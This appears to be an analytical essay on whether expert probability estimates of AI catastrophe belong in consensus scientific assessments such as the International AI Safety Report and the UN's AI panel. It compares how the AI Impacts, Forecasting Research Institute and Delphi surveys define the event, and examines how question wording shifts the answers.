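# Whether expert probability estimates of AI catastrophe belong in a consensus scientific assessment

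## What a consensus scientific assessment is and the choice it faces

A scientific assessment is a report for governments in which experts review and weigh the existing research on a subject without recommending a policy. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Its members are countries, and scientists write its reports. There are now two series of assessments on artificial intelligence. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the panel published a preliminary report in July 2026.

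Both bodies write about the possibility that AI causes a very large-scale disaster. Surveys and forecasting panels have asked AI researchers and others how probable such a disaster is, and many of the median estimates fall between about 1% and 10%. Whether these estimates belong in an assessment depends on how good they are, what the assessment is for, and who is responsible for its claims.

An assessment draws on research that other people have done. In its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, the General Assembly charged the UN Panel with "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Researchers who write a paper present a new result, argue for it and take sole responsibility for it. If a rival group publishes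 the opposite result, an assessment has to address both papers. The IPCC (2013), in its procedures for preparing reports, requires lead authors to identify disparate views that have significant scientific support, together with the arguments for them.

An expert petition makes a demand and does not weigh the evidence. Its signatories all agree because people who disagree don't sign. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter calling for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a Reuters story relayed by the news agency Report. One signatory was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who also chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. A scientist can therefore sign a petition while also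 overseeing an assessment that is not allowed to make demands.

Policy advice also ends in a request, but a government or institution commissions it. Before the UN had the Panel, it had an advisory group of this kind, the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. In 2024, that group proposed creating both a scientific panel and a regular intergovernmental dialogue. The UN's *FAQ* on the Panel contrasts the temporary, policy-oriented group with the Panel, a standing body that produces annual scientific assessments.

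An estimate of 5%, for example, could appear in any of these documents. Readers of a survey paper will take it as the survey's finding, and readers of a petition will take it as a reason for the demand. Much of the difficulty arises because readers of an assessment are apt to take it as the state of the science, unless the wording makes clear that it is not.

### Who signs off the text

The word "consensus" covers quite different arrangements. In one, the authors have full discretion. *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), from the UK government, sets rules that give the Chair the final say on the AI Safety Report's scope, who writes it, and its content, down to the wording. Each country nominates a representative to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. If the nominees cannot agree, the Chair decides, and a nominee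 who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. In a press release, the UK government named the IPCC as one inspiration for these rules, but it did not adopt the IPCC's requirement that governments approve the text.

Those rules formally covered only the first report, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe much the same division of labour for the 2026 edition. The writing team, led by the Chair, "jointly had full discretion over its content", while the nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback. They add that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any supporting government. The Chair has ultimate responsibility for the report, but no one has personally vouched for each sentence. The report is a consensus document only in a loose sense,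 and its authority rests on the standing of its writers and the breadth of its review.

The UN Panel's 40 members work by broad consensus and serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommended them from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Governments may nominate candidates, vote on the list, and question the Co-Chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year. Resolution 79/325 gives them no power to amend or approve what the Panel writes, and the United Nations states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members claim full discretion over the content and describe it as a "broad consensus" in which nobody has to endorse every point. The report can therefore include a sentence that some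 members reject, and readers cannot tell how many do.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel has a mandate to document disagreement but has smoothed it over, without explaining what counts as consensus or what happens to a minority view. They also find it unclear whether states filter the text. The UN has answered the second complaint on paper. The first still stands, and the problem goes back to the negotiations over the Panel. Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes them in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By his account, the bloc wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the Panel, richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel, and the negotiators settled for a vague resolution with no rules of procedure. The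 Panel's own leadership now has to write the rules.

The Panel is independent of governments, but not every government supports it. In February 2026 the US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (Euronews, 2026).

Governments endorse different parts of the IPCC's work to different degrees. Each major report has a short summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line. Their delegates discuss every sentence, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it, until they agree. The long chapters behind the summary get a weaker endorsement, which the IPCC (2024) calls "acceptance". Governments recognise the chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view without having gone through them line by line. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters, and the cover of an accepted report must carry the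 words "not approved in detail". A middle grade, "adoption", applies section by section to the longer part of the IPCC's synthesis reports. The weakest status belongs to the proceedings of expert workshops, which the IPCC publishes with a prominent notice that it does not endorse their conclusions. So even within one institution, what it means for a number to be "in the assessment" depends on which part of the document contains it.

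Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to dismiss a sentence afterwards as the opinion of some scientists, because the government has agreed to it. But approval takes time and exposes the assessment to politics. Oweke puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years and notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could change the wording of the annual report by a two-thirds vote on each amendment and add dissenting footnotes. The General Assembly did not create such a council.

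### What kind of number is at issue

An insurer can estimate the yearly chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there is no such count for AI catastrophes. A researcher who puts the chance of one at 5% is giving a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly they expect the event given what they know. They are as confident that the catastrophe will happen as that a ball drawn blindly from an urn of 100 balls, 5 of them red, will be red. If drawing a red ball seems more likely to them, their estimate should be lower than 5%.

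Probability estimates must be consistent with one another. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%, and extinction by 2050 cannot be more probable than extinction by 2100, because anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. Within these rules, two people can look at the same evidence and answer 1% and 20% without either making a mistake in logic.

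Relying on judgement does not make the numbers arbitrary. Weather forecasters also use judgement, and anyone can check their forecasts by counting how often it rained on the days when they gave a 70% chance of rain. The match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration. It cannot be checked this way for a catastrophe that would happen at most once, which is one reason why scientists disagree about the standing of these estimates.

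Expert elicitation means asking experts for numerical judgements, and its methods vary a good deal. In a mass survey, the organisers send the same questionnaire to everyone in a defined group. The AI Impacts survey, for instance, goes to researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Respondents normally answer alone and don't have to give reasons. Each answer counts equally, even if one respondent has studied the question for years and another had never considered it before the survey. The organisers then publish the median, and careful ones also publish the spread.

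Structured expert judgement uses a small panel and a fixed protocol. A facilitator defines the quantity precisely, reviews the evidence with the panel, and asks for a best guess, a range and reasons. Often the experts also answer questions whose answers the facilitator already knows, and those who do well get more weight in the final figure. This takes far more work per person, and the result depends heavily on who picked the panel.

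The two methods also produce different kinds of finding. A survey median describes the middle of a group's opinion, and it can be accurate even if that opinion is worthless as a forecast. A weighted panel result is meant to estimate the event itself, so it fails if the estimate is bad. Forecasts of catastrophe are a harder case than other forecasts, which already have a place in AI assessment. Bengio and colleagues drew on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers more specific scenarios.

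### Three ways to treat the numbers

An assessment can leave the probabilities out and describe in words how a catastrophe might come about, what evidence bears on each step and what remains unknown. The UN Panel has already taken this approach. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the Panel's first thematic brief neither predicts a severe loss of control (AI systems acting outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it) nor treats the uncertainty as reassuring. Leaving the probabilities out avoids lending false precision to a guess, but officials may still find the published figures elsewhere, without the caveats. The Panel's mandate may also be a reason to include them. The United Nations describes the Panel's task as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus, and experts' estimates of catastrophe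 are one of the places where the disagreement is easiest to see.

The second option is to report an estimate without endorsing it. The authors would state the median that a particular group gave in answer to a particular question, how many people answered, and how widely the answers varied. Anyone could check this statement against the published survey results. A member of the Panel who thinks the risk is negligible could accept it, and so could one who thinks it is 50%. Reporting a survey also fits within an instruction to synthesise existing research. However, readers may remember the number and forget whose estimate it was. The authors also exercise judgement when they choose which surveys to mention, even if they describe each one neutrally.

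The remaining option is for the assessment to give its own figure or range for the chance of catastrophe. This would be a claim about the world, and its authors would have to defend it as they defend their other findings. Whether they could agree on a number depends heavily on how the assessment is approved. A writing team under one Chair could in principle settle on a figure. In an IPCC-style summary, every delegation would have to accept it. On the UN Panel, a member who privately thinks the chance is 1% and another who privately thinks it is 30% may broadly agree that the risk deserves attention, but they would not agree, even broadly, that the chance is 5%.

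The Panel will face this choice soon. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). Governments will consider the report at the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York, which Fudan University, in *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), dates to May. Later that year the General Assembly will review its wider agreement on digital cooperation, and under resolution 79/325 it may then decide whether the Panel's terms of reference continue. Expectations have also risen, with Secretary-General António Guterres urging member states on 23 November 2026 to agree on a framework for managing AI risks by the following year, as reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Tucker and colleagues have asked the Panel to adopt calibrated language for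 confidence and uncertainty, meaning fixed terms for how strong the evidence behind a statement is. The same rules could include a policy on catastrophe estimates.

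## What event the published probabilities refer to

A policy on catastrophe estimates would first have to identify the event each estimate refers to. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and panels, asked one group of experts several questions about AI disasters. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median answers. The median estimate was 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. It was 0.08% for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030, if AI progresses slowly. The first estimate is almost 800 times the second, and because the same panel gave both in the same survey, the gap comes from the questions and not from the choice of panel.

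A probability of AI catastrophe means little unless the question specifies the event, the deadline, the cause and the conditions. The event could be 50 deaths or 800 million. The cause is hard to define, since a nuclear war that starts with a false alarm from an AI system could count as an AI catastrophe or as a nuclear one. The conditions are what the forecaster must assume, for instance that AI will progress quickly or that governments won't intervene.

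### Four studies and their definitions

The AI Impacts survey of 2023 is the largest of the four studies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Each respondent received, at random, one of three versions of a question about extinction. The first, general version was about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The second was about the probability that human inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The third was limited to the next 100 years, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The first two versions had no deadline, so a respondent who answered 5% could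 have been thinking of the next decade or the next thousand years.

The control version received the highest probabilities, which is odd because every catastrophe that fits it also fits the general version. No single respondent could rate the control version as more likely without contradicting themselves. But different people answered the two versions, and the wording may have influenced them.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents a separate question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to assume that it will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

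AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results as of late 2025. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, listed them as "coming soon" in an FAQ on its methodology. The journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), covers only 2022 and 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with an accurate record on short-term questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups spent months trying to persuade each other and mostly failed. The organisers distinguished catastrophe, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, from extinction, in which AI wipes out humanity or cuts the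 population below 5,000. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the Institute, the median AI expert put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and extinction at 3%, while the median superforecaster put them at 2.13% and 0.38%. Only about 30 AI experts answered, and Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' median extinction estimate.

In its 2026 survey, the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute kept the threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years, but asked for separate answers under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by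 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, in which experts answered anonymously over several rounds and could revise their ratings after reading other people's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk for the following five years, each covering only the risks they knew about. Assuming that organisations and governments continue their existing practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a mean probability of catastrophic harm of at least 10%. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

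Saeri and colleagues set a much lower bar for "catastrophic" than the tournament did. A risk qualifies if it causes any one of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a civilisational scale to something intangible such as privacy or democratic norms, so it need not kill anyone. Losses of $100 billion are not far above those from ordinary crime. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. LEAP's organisers also used a threshold of $100 billion, but their threshold for deaths was 50 rather than a million. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

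A reader also cannot combine the 18 figures into an overall probability. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. If they mostly described the same few disasters, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. For instance, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon would fall under two of their headings.

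The table below uses figures from Grace and colleagues, Hadshar, the Forecasting Research Institute and Saeri and colleagues. The Delphi figures are means, and the rest are medians unless marked otherwise. A mean can be far above the median when a minority of respondents give very high answers, as they did in the AI Impacts survey.

| Study and group | Event | Deadline | Conditions | Probability |
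|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey 2023, general version | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None stated | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| AI Impacts survey 2023, control version | Same outcome, through human inability to control advanced AI | None | None stated | 10% (mean 19.4%) |
| AI Impacts survey 2023, 100-year version | Same as the general version | 100 years | None stated | 5% (mean 14.4%) |
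| AI Impacts survey 2023, long-run impact | Impact on humanity is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | None | High-level machine intelligence will exist | 5% (mean 9%) |
| Tournament 2022 | AI causes the death of over 10% of humans within five years | 2100 | None stated | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| Tournament 2022 | AI causes extinction or cuts the population below 5,000 | 2100 | None stated | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
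| LEAP 2026, experts | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Slow AI progress | 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
| LEAP 2026, experts | Same | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 1%, 5%, 10% |
| LEAP 2026, experts | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | None stated | 62% |
| Delphi study 2026 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, for each risk | Late 2030 | No additional AI-specific mitigations | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
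| Delphi study 2026 | Same | Late 2030 | Pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations | Over 10% for 5 risks, at least 5% for all 24 |

Some percentages cited alongside these probabilities are shares of respondents rather than chances of a catastrophe. In the AI Impacts survey, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 10%. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues discuss, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, but someone who finds such an event plausible may still give it only a 1% chance.

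### What counts as caused by AI

The most prominent numbers from the 2022 tournament cover catastrophe from every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, not just AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* leads with the median expert's estimates of a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, against 9% and 1% for superforecasters. A writer who took the 20% for an estimate of AI risk would overstate the AI experts' figure of 12% and confuse two different groups of experts.

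The LEAP organisers asked experts for the probability, by 2100, of a catastrophe from any cause and of an AI-related one. Under rapid progress, the median estimates were 15% and 10%. The Institute also computed AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The median share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

The experts' written reasons suggest that they disagreed partly about what "caused by AI" means. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share rejected this and treated the other routes as substantial risks of their own. Two experts could agree on how likely an engineered pandemic is, and on how much a chatbot would help its makers, and still disagree about whether AI caused it. The Institute's summary leaves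 the meaning unclear, because it describes the event as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in others. A war in which AI was one of several contributing factors would count as "AI-related" but not as "directly caused by AI".

### Conditional and unconditional probabilities

A conditional probability is the chance of an event on the assumption that something else is true. The LEAP figures are conditional on the pace of AI progress. For an unconditional probability, the forecaster weighs up all the ways the future might go. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the two kinds would be related like this:

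P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow)

Take someone who accepts the LEAP medians for 2100, which are 10% and 2%. If they think rapid progress has a 25% chance, their unconditional probability is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If they think rapid progress has a 75% chance, it is 8%. They haven't changed their mind about how dangerous AI would be in either scenario, only about how soon powerful AI will arrive. (A real calculation would need scenarios in between. It would also have to start from each expert's own answers, since combining medians doesn't generally give the median of the combined answers.)

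Unconditional figures therefore combine opinions about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and how dangerous it would be, which readers may want to separate. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arisen by 2070, defining it roughly as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or a transformation just as profound. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's earlier forecasts. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%.

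The unconditional probability of extinction can't be lower than the probability of AGI multiplied by the probability of extinction given AGI. So a superforecaster who gave exactly the two median answers would have to put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than 22.5% (0.225 ÷ 1). The low headline figure would then reflect doubt that AGI would arrive by 2070 more than confidence that it would be safe.

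However, the organisers asked in the follow-up question only for the probability of human extinction given AGI. They dropped the threshold of 5,000 survivors and did not specify AI as the cause. Some participants may have included nuclear war or pandemics in their conditional answers, in which case the two numbers describe different events and the 22.5% limit does not follow.

Some forecasts go out of date faster than others. The tournament's participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. An assessment that quoted their unconditional figures in 2027 would also be repeating their 2022 views about how fast AI would develop. A figure conditional on rapid progress, such as LEAP's 10%, goes out of date more slowly because readers can judge for themselves how likely rapid progress now is.

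For governments, the most important condition is how they themselves respond to the risk. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to rate each risk twice, once with no additional mitigations and once with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by organisations and governments. The mean probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers. The researchers deliberately left the mitigations vague, so experts may have pictured different policies, but the estimates at least distinguish a world with a policy response from one without.

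Most forecasts don't separate the risk without new protective rules from the risk with them. Some LEAP experts expected smaller disasters to prompt such rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, and their low probabilities already include that response. An official who read such a figure as the risk of doing nothing, and therefore did nothing, would be relying on a forecast based on the expectation that rules would be adopted.

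*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard University. The question was adapted from the general version of the AI Impacts survey, with an added parenthetical about "unimpeded" AI development. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The added condition may explain very little of this difference, because the audience had chosen to attend, picked from bands instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later.

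### Why "extinction or disempowerment" is not "extinction"

The AI Impacts median of 5% is for either of two outcomes, human extinction or permanent disempowerment without extinction. It is easily shortened to "a 5% chance of human extinction", and Grace and colleagues do something similar when they present these results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" A respondent who answered 5% might put 4% on extinction and 1% on permanent disempowerment. Another might put all 5% on people surviving with no say over their future. Each respondent's combined answer therefore sets an upper limit on their probability of extinction, but no lower limit above zero.

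In her *FAQ*, Grace correctly applies the same logic from a narrow event to a wider one. She argues that if the median respondent gives at least 5% for the next 100 years, the group as a whole must think the chance is at least 5% for all time. The minimum does not carry over from "extinction or disempowerment" to "extinction", because extinction alone is the narrower event.

Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment. She included disempowerment to cover outcomes that effectively end humanity even if people survive. She sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for a small share of the probability. Several respondents wrote in about other outcomes, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is a reason not to shorten the description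 to "extinction".

The tournament gives some idea of how much the choice of event can matter. The AI experts rated catastrophe four times as likely as extinction, and superforecasters rated it more than five times as likely. Hadshar's summary of their arguments helps explain the gap. Sceptics of extinction pointed to the logistics of killing everyone, and to the millions of people in very remote places whom an AI system would have little reason to hunt down. These are decent reasons to give extinction a low probability, but they have almost no bearing on disempowerment, because a system that controlled the world's economies and armies could leave remote villages alone. A reader who finds the arguments persuasive should therefore lower their estimate of extinction, but may have no reason to lower their estimate of the combined outcome.

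### Whether the figures can form a joint range

Perhaps an assessment shouldn't give a range at all. The argument is that a range is meaningful only if all the numbers in it refer to the same event, and the published numbers refer to different events.

The requirement that the event be the same is hard to fault. One could assemble a range from 0.38% to 21.5% from these studies, but the low end would be the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 and the high end an estimate of harm by 2030 that might be purely financial. Readers would take the whole spread as uncertainty about one disaster, when much of it comes from differences in definition. The common summary that estimates fall between about 1% and 10% has the same problem. It correctly describes many of the published medians, but experts have not assigned that range to any single event.

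Some of the published probabilities do refer to roughly the same event, however. The tournament and LEAP use the same deadlines and the same threshold, the death of more than 10% of people within five years. For a catastrophe by 2100, the tournament medians are 2.13% and 12% and the LEAP medians are 2% and 10%, a range of about 2% to 12%. For one by 2050, the range across the same studies is about 0.7% to 5%. These ranges still mix conditional with unconditional answers and combine forecasts made almost four years apart. The LEAP figures that assume the slow scenario are irrelevant to a reader who thinks AI has already progressed faster than that.

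The AI Impacts and Delphi figures have to stay outside such a range, but they don't necessarily conflict with it. Saeri and colleagues note that the tournament's estimates for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, were far lower than theirs, and that they used a more lenient definition. Estimates should be higher for a million deaths than for 800 million.

An assessment could instead report each figure with its own definition. Every statement would then be accurate, and the authors wouldn't need to choose the best definition. But definitions tend to get lost when people repeat the numbers. MIT's web page about the Delphi study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the result for 18 of 24 risks in its list of main findings but leaves the thresholds until further down. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous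 capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions", and mentions the $100 billion threshold only later. Saeri and colleagues themselves write that the tournament's forecasters put extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but that was the AI experts' median, about eight times the superforecasters'.

These lapses are a reason to put the definition in the same sentence as the number, where it is harder to drop, and to avoid figures that were not answers to a written question. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists the personal estimates of well-known people, including 10% to 20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. An assessment can't attach a definition to an estimate if the person who gave it never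 stated one.

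## Whether the answers reflect beliefs or the wording of the question

Two questions can describe the same event and still get different answers. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in wording that should not matter. Critics can build an objection to catastrophe estimates on it, and a better definition of the event would not meet that objection:

- Changes in wording that should not matter move experts' answers.
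- Nobody has a good reason to trust one wording over the others.
- Therefore a published figure such as 5% is a product of the question, and does not show what the experts believe.

If the answers depend on how the question was worded, that would count against even the most cautious use of the figures. An assessment that reports a survey without endorsing it still implies that the respondents believe what they answered. If they would have answered 0.001% to a slightly different question, it would be accurate but misleading to report that the median researcher said 5%.

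### Dates that move by decades

The best-documented framing effects in AI surveys concern dates. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents when high-level machine intelligence, which outperforms human workers at every task, would become feasible. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked 774 respondents when machines would be able to outperform human workers in every occupation, and that combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should not be much later than the first.

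The gap between the forecast dates for the two milestones also appeared in earlier surveys. In 2022 the dates were 2060 and 2164. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that in the 2016 survey they were 45 and 120 years away, even though the organisers had worded the two questions to be logically equivalent. But the gap is much smaller for the early part of the forecast. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of the first milestone by 2027 and of the second by 2037.

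Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they offer several possibilities. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to. If respondents understood the two questions differently, part of the gap is a difference in meaning and not a framing effect, and the gap is weaker evidence for the objection than its size suggests.

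A second gap, between two wordings of the same question, is harder to dismiss. The organisers asked a randomly chosen half of the respondents how likely a milestone was within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years (the "fixed-years" wording). They asked the other half how many years it would take before the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90% (the "fixed-probabilities" wording). Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve, so a person with a settled view should give the same curve either way. But the 50% date for machines that can do every task was 34 years away (roughly 2057) with fixed years and 17 years away (roughly 2040) with fixed probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight.

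*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, reports effects of this kind in all of its prediction questions and in the pilot studies. It found no clear guidance on which wording is more accurate, so it averaged the two.

The choice between fixing the probabilities and fixing the years in a question may even affect whether experts seem to have changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares some machine learning researchers' answers from 2016 with their answers from 2019. The 27 who received fixed probabilities showed no detectable change in their forecasts for human-level AI, while the 22 who received fixed years did. These groups are too small for the difference to be strong evidence.

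In 2023, 196 respondents, about 7% of the sample, contradicted themselves within a single question at least once, rating a milestone less likely to be reached by a later date than by an earlier one. The organisers removed those answers.

Some changes of wording, however, have little effect. Grace and colleagues added an example about bias in AI models to their definition of AI safety research, and it made practically no difference to how highly 1,329 respondents thought society should prioritise the research. In the 2019 survey, calling advanced AI "high-level" rather than "human-level" made no significant difference to the impact respondents expected it to have, although a sample of 373 could have missed a modest effect.

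### Four wordings of the risk question

Researchers might have stable views about danger even if they have none about dates. In her FAQ, Grace argues that the risk result is robust because four different wordings produced medians of 5% or 10%. She says her team varied the wording deliberately to test this, because they knew from earlier surveys that answers are sensitive to framing.

The medians make the answers look more stable than they are. People tend to give probabilities in round numbers, and the spread of the answers suggests that these respondents did too. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points for the general version of the extinction question and 29 points for the version about losing control of AI. Quartiles of 1% and 20% would produce the first span, and quartiles of 1% and 30% would produce the second. If most answers fall on round numbers such as 1%, 5%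 and 10%, the median can stay at 5% while opinion shifts substantially, and then jump to 10%.

The means are more sensitive to these shifts. The control version's mean was 3.2 percentage points higher, or about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with means of 20.5% and 15.7%.

A likely reason is that the control version gives respondents something to picture. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder suspect whose DNA matched the evidence. They gave more weight to the possibility of a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would also match. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" is vague, but easier to imagine than "future AI advances".

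The difference is even larger when the question mentions good outcomes, as the one about long-run impact does. The mean for "extremely bad" was little more than half the mean for the general extinction question, although the medians were the same. One would expect the "extremely bad" mean to be at least as high, because extinction and permanent disempowerment would presumably both count as "extremely bad", and the long-run question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should if anything raise the probability.

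Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of its questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. That assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the answers, because the question that contains it produced the lowest mean of the four. His broader complaint is more plausible, because asking only about extinction directs attention to it, and the mean was lower when the question also included good outcomes.

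Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. His criticism of the vagueness is fair, but more detail would not necessarily lower the estimates, since the version of the question that mentions a cause produced higher estimates. Grace replied to critics that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. This is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't show that the answers are independent of the wording.

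### The "1 in X" experiment

All four wordings in the AI Impacts survey ask for a percentage, and none gives respondents examples of very small probabilities. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament surveyed the public using a different answer format and included such examples, the estimates fell sharply.

Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described the experiment in an interview, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). The organisers recruited college graduates, 912 of them in the first round, through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. Both medians were between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

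The organisers then went back to the same sample with ten examples of events and their probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of each catastrophe. The median was 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. The AI estimate had fallen by a factor of 600,000.

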